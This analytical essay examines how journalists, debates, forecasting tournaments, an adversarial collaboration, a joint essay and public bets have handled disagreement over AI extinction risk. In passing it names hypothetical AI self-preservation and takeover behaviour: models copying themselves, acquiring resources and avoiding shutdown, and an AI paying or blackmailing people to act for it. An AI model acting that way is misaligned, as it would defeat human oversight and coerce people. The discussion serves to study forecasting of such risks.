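Some attacks are on AI safety advocates themselves. Singal complains that commentators dismiss them as odd because many come from the rationalist movement, a community devoted to clearer thinking that includes some people with unconventional private lives. He criticizes a New York Times column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that alarming talk from AI leaders reflects how rationalists have always thought about AI, rather than secret evidence the leaders have seen.

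Singal is right that a strange lifestyle has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but Newport's argument is relevant to how much weight insiders' fears deserve. If Coxon's colleagues feared extinction before they joined Anthropic, their fear is little evidence of what they saw there. We would learn more from knowing how many of them became more worried after they started work, and why.

### Whom the news treats as an expert

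As an example of journalists deferring to the people who build AI, Ball cites a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". The presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Asking how anyone arrives at such a number would have been more useful.

Bender, quoted in Prospect, thinks journalists too readily believe industry insiders, whether they praise AI or fear it, and ignore critics or put them in a separate "sceptics box". She wants to hear from many more kinds of experts. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says that rules built around "a future fantasy" would distract from governing the technology that already exists.

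In 2018, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements.

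These figures support Bender's view that industry dominates the news about AI, but they predate ChatGPT by four years and can't show whether journalists believed what companies told them. A simple count would also describe the events of September 2026 poorly. Coxon came from industry but used his interviews to attack two of its leading companies, so a researcher could reasonably count him as an insider or as a critic. CNN's interview with him was widely reported, but the critics got space too. The New York Times published Newport's column, and Prospect published a long essay by Ball.

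A better study would record both where each source worked and what they were asked about. For example, if an article describes AI causing a pandemic, the researcher could check whether the reporter spoke to anyone who studies pandemics.

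## What happens when opponents engage each other directly

Reporters usually interview one side of the AI debate at a time, so skeptics and proponents can talk to the press for years without having to answer each other. Some have engaged each other directly, through a staged debate, a tournament that paid for good arguments, joint research and public bets. If the dispute persists mainly because each side hasn't heard the other's case, these encounters should have reduced their disagreement.

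### A vote before and after

On June 22, 2023, four researchers debated in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued that it does. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Benjamin Riley counts among the skeptics, argued that it doesn't. It was one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that polls the audience before and after each debate. The side that gains votes wins.

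Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI poses such a threat, 33% disagreed, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The result shown at the end of the video was 61% agreement. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the voting system broke down in the hall, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Nobody has said how many people replied. A reader of the post later copied a revised tally of 64% to 36% from the organizers' website.

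On the revised figures, the skeptics gained about three points, which could easily come from differences in who answered the email. Even with a perfect count, a small shift toward the minority would be weak evidence of persuasion, because people changing their minds at random would also produce one. If a tenth of each camp had switched, the majority would have lost 6.7 points, gained 3.3 and ended at 63.6%. The totals are also consistent with either 3% or 69% of the audience changing sides, with most of the switches canceling out in the latter case.

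The vote also grouped together people who had incompatible reasons for voting "no". LeCun and Mitchell both argued for that side, but by von Wendt's account, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell doubted that it would arrive in the foreseeable future.

Von Wendt is openly partisan. He thought his side had by far the stronger case, and he would have counted himself among the 8% who weren't prepared to change their minds. One of his readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved toward Bengio, because the reader already knew and accepted everything the skeptics had said. So an audience vote can move toward the side that argued worse.

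The written discussion afterward corrected at least one error. Von Wendt had written that Bengio put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. A commenter writing as Bengio explained that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop, and von Wendt fixed the post. People who mishear a number at a live debate usually leave without being corrected, which is one reason to agree with Pinker, who turned down a live debate with Alexander in 2026.

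### Paying people to persuade

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave its participants months instead of an evening. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The tournament also rewarded explanations that helped other people forecast better.

Even so, neither group persuaded the other much, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The median AI expert finished with a 12% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 2.13%. On extinction, the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups were much closer on the near future. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, and both forecasts were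 years too late.

Critics of the tournament thought it had not given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought otherwise. Another participant noticed that the teams wrote to each other less as the tournament went on.

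### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next study, run in April and May 2023, partly to test these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree carry out a study together on terms both sides accept. The "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" group were 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. People in the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended them.

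The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group, where each had to summarize the other's views. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from organizations such as DeepMind. The concerned group had no equivalent course in skepticism, so the concerned side had more chances to persuade.

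The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

| Estimated chance of existential catastrophe | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
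| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The discussions account for only part of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, which is why the skeptics' average fell while their median rose. All 22 people took part in the discussions, so it is impossible to know how much their estimates would have changed without the discussions.

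Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain this result well. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, and the concerned group listed much the same skeptical arguments as the skeptics did. Both lists included, for example, the points that killing every last person is very hard and that the case for extinction relies more on theory than evidence. The skeptics summarized the concerned group's arguments about as well. Some people still complained that the others misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But if 80 hours isn't enough to resolve that kind of misunderstanding, an article or a podcast won't be either.

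#### The search for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of them due to resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers could then work out the estimate for the case where it didn't happen, because the two must average out to what the person believes now:

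estimate now = (chance of event × estimate if it happens) + (chance of no event × estimate if it doesn't)

Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives some event a 35% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. She must then lower her estimate to 15.7% if it doesn't. A question is a good crux for her if both answers are reasonably likely and either would change her estimate substantially.

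The same arithmetic limits what skeptics can say would change their minds. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. So skeptics who struggle to name a likely event that would alarm them aren't necessarily being stubborn.

The question most likely to narrow the disagreement between the two groups was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. The study illustrates the question's effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

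| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Chance of catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If they find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the pair's two probabilities for the event into one of about 22.2%. The gap to expect in 2030 is therefore:

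0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is one point less than the gap today. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5%. The one-point reduction comes entirely from the case in which evaluators don't find the abilities and Yael's estimate falls. If they do find them, the gap will widen, because Yael's estimate will rise far more than Blake's.

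The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the question by itself, because evaluators would have to conclude that a model has all three abilities. People who read about the attack could still honestly disagree about how close it came to meeting that requirement.

Several topics that dominate public argument were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of extinction risk at all on learning whether American economic growth had averaged 4% a year until 2030, whether AI had become a partisan issue, or whether the government had required tests before release. Skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve new mathematical problems by 2030 than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), but learning that it had done so would have moved the median skeptic's estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and would have made the concerned group slightly less worried.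 Judging by these answers, the mathematical results of late 2026 should have done little to settle the argument about extinction, even if they embarrassed people who doubted what AI could do.

#### Whose change of mind would count

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, while the skeptics' median would not change. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters as a group would become worried. If they did, the skeptics' median would rise from about 0.1% to 1%.

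This need not be tribal, though it looks that way. If a doctor you trust stops recommending a drug, you may reasonably assume that she has seen new evidence, but you can't assume the same of a doctor you consider careless. However, people who follow only such signals will learn of a mistake only after the people they trust, who share it, have noticed.

All these answers describe how people expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about that. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their views, yet policy news moved three of them within weeks. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. After about ten minutes considering a scenario in which AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. After about an hour on a more careful version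 of the question, it was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

#### A disagreement about when

The groups agreed on more than you would expect from their labels. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. The groups were also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

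| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. This shows that these skeptics are not complacent. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

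But much of the agreement comes from asking a broader question about a period that nobody knows how to forecast. The years before 2100 matter most to a government deciding what to do now, and for those years the concerned group's figure is more than four times the skeptics'. The concerned group's median date for when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

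The skeptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought a few important tasks might still need people long after AI had mastered the rest, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and society to hold back systems that were dangerous or too expensive. The concerned group replied that an AI could pay or blackmail people to act for it, and that once AI reaches human level it will speed up its own development.

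Some of the disagreement was about how to reason and had little to do with AI. Skeptics tended to list everything that must go wrong before humanity dies out, while concerned participants listed everything that must go right for it to survive. Such a list makes whichever outcome it is applied to look unlikely. For example, five independent conditions with a 70% chance each have only a 17% chance of all holding. Choosing between the lists requires knowing what would happen by default, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

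Faster economic growth would not have settled the disagreement either. The concerned group's median gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the skeptics' median gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But both groups were divided over what such growth would imply. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk and four no difference. Some thought it would show that people had AI under control, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

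### Rivals who wrote an essay together

Members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams published a joint essay in Asterisk Magazine in November 2025. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen looked for statements they could all endorse, without having to make forecasts or persuade anyone.

They opened with how far apart they were. Kapoor et al. write that the *AI 2027* side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps with superintelligence, tiny factories that build things atom by atom, and swarms of machines around the sun to collect its energy. Kapoor and Narayanan still expected gradual growth. Kapoor et al. nevertheless agree on these points:

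- AI may still fail at some routine tasks in 2029, because unusual cases continue to trip it up, and may remain unfit for work that demands very high reliability.
- Its economic impact will still be comparable to the internet's.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe.
- AI systems should not control critical systems on their own.
- Developers should be open about what they build, and independent auditors should check it.
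- Governments need the capacity to track the industry.
- Nobody should let AI improve itself without outside monitoring.
- It is good for useful AI to spread through the economy.

The list is substantial, especially on policy. People who expect superintelligence within a few years and people who think the idea is incoherent both want audits and disclosure, so legislators can require them without first deciding who is right about 2030. The point about self-improvement goes further than one might expect from Kapoor and Narayanan, who had said they didn't consider it a crux.

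Some of the agreement depends on loose wording. AI Futures Project had earlier attacked the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. The joint essay says only that training isn't enough, which people can accept whether they think outside controls are sufficient or expect them to fail against a superintelligence. Nothing in the list indicates that anyone changed their forecasts, either. In its September guide, AI as Normal Technology had argued that a "middle ground" between the two positions is hard to find. The joint essay doesn't contradict that, since it identifies policies that make sense on either view and doesn't settle on a view halfway between.

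According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That is far more informative than a general promise to follow the evidence. But people will disagree about whether a 2026 product meets the description, since he didn't say how general the assistant must be or how often it may fail.

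### Putting money on it

A bet forces its makers to deal with such gaps in advance. They have to agree on an event, a deadline, a judge and the stakes. The stakes also reveal something about what each person believes, because a bet is worth taking only if one's chance of winning is high enough:

chance needed to break even = amount risked ÷ (amount risked + amount to be won)

At equal stakes, that chance is 50%. Someone who risks $90 to win $10 needs to be right 90% of the time.

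#### The llama with a bell on its tail

In 2022 Scott Alexander bet $100 with a reader who goes by Vitor that image models would soon be able to follow complicated instructions. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time, often drew everything it was asked for but attached details to the wrong figures or objects. Alexander and Vitor agreed on five descriptions, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if the model produced a picture that was right in every detail for at least three of the five descriptions.

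After about three months, Alexander announced that he had won, citing pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen couldn't be used to draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the descriptions with robots. He had also judged the pictures himself. Readers objected to the substitution and to several details, and he withdrew the claim. By 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw all five scenes, and he claimed the win again that July.

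Alexander was right about the direction of progress but declared victory too early, a mistake an independent judge would have prevented. The two had specified the number of pictures but not who would judge them or whether anyone could change the wording. The result also doesn't settle whether the model understands how the parts of a scene fit together. Vitor could accept that the pictures are right and still doubt that it does, especially since the five descriptions had been on the internet for three years. Anyone can test this by asking the model for five new scenes.

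#### Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It covers ten tasks, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Kind of task | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same with a new novel; learn almost any new video game within hours |
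| Reliable work | Write short biographies without inventions; write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from plain instructions; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |
| Outstanding work, with little or no human help | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize |

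If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, and Marcus needs only about 9%. Marcus could accept these odds without being very skeptical, since plenty of people who expect dramatic progress by 2027 would take them too. Brundage must have been very confident, unless he was willing to pay for publicity or didn't mind giving to charity.

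The bet is still open. Brundage can miss two tasks, so even if AI does everything in the first two rows, he needs one success in the last row. The mathematical task seems within reach given the machine-checked proofs of 2026, though it covers arbitrary proofs from the literature, and the scores on ARC Prize's games are encouraging for the video-game task. The Riemann proof is the best candidate for a discovery of the highest rank. But an expert steered Claude toward it, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to be lenient about both to count it. Marcus seems more likely to win, partly because he got terms under which even very impressive progress might not be enough.

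#### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so the optimist usually pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

This gets around the problem of collecting, but it doesn't reveal much about either man's probabilities. Doubling a sum in 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year, so a person with no fear of AI might borrow on those terms. Such a bet can't show whether someone believes in a smaller risk, because ordinary interest outweighs it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to repay about $111 for every $100 received now, but an ordinary ten-year loan at 4% would require repaying $148. Bets are therefore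 better suited to the nearer steps in an argument, such as what AI can do by a given year.

### The people who say yes

People who agree to face an opponent are unusually open-minded, which may be a reason to discount these results. In the adversarial collaboration, the organizers selected for this trait by looking for people who were good at collaborating, and moderators stepped in when exchanges turned combative.

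The two groups barely moved, and people who are less patient and aren't paid for their time would presumably have moved even less, so that objection makes the result more discouraging. It would be a serious objection if the groups had ended up agreeing, because nobody could then expect the same from ordinary opponents. It applies more strongly to the joint essay, where five people who were willing to write together may have found agreement that many of their allies would reject.

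Selection also worked in the other direction, because the Forecasting Research Institute recruited only skeptics below 1% and worried people it expected to be above 10%. People in between may be easier to persuade. Bets select for confidence even more strongly, since someone who is unsure has no reason to risk $20,000 to win $2,000. People's reports of their own openness are a poor guide, judging by the Munk audience, nearly all of whom said they might change their minds.

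Scholars in other fields have had somewhat better results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with an opponent whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory had turned out to hold under different conditions. These are self-reports, and some researchers may remember themselves as more flexible than they were. But many of them had new results to explain from studies they had run together, whereas the people who argued about extinction for eight weeks had only each other's arguments and current news.
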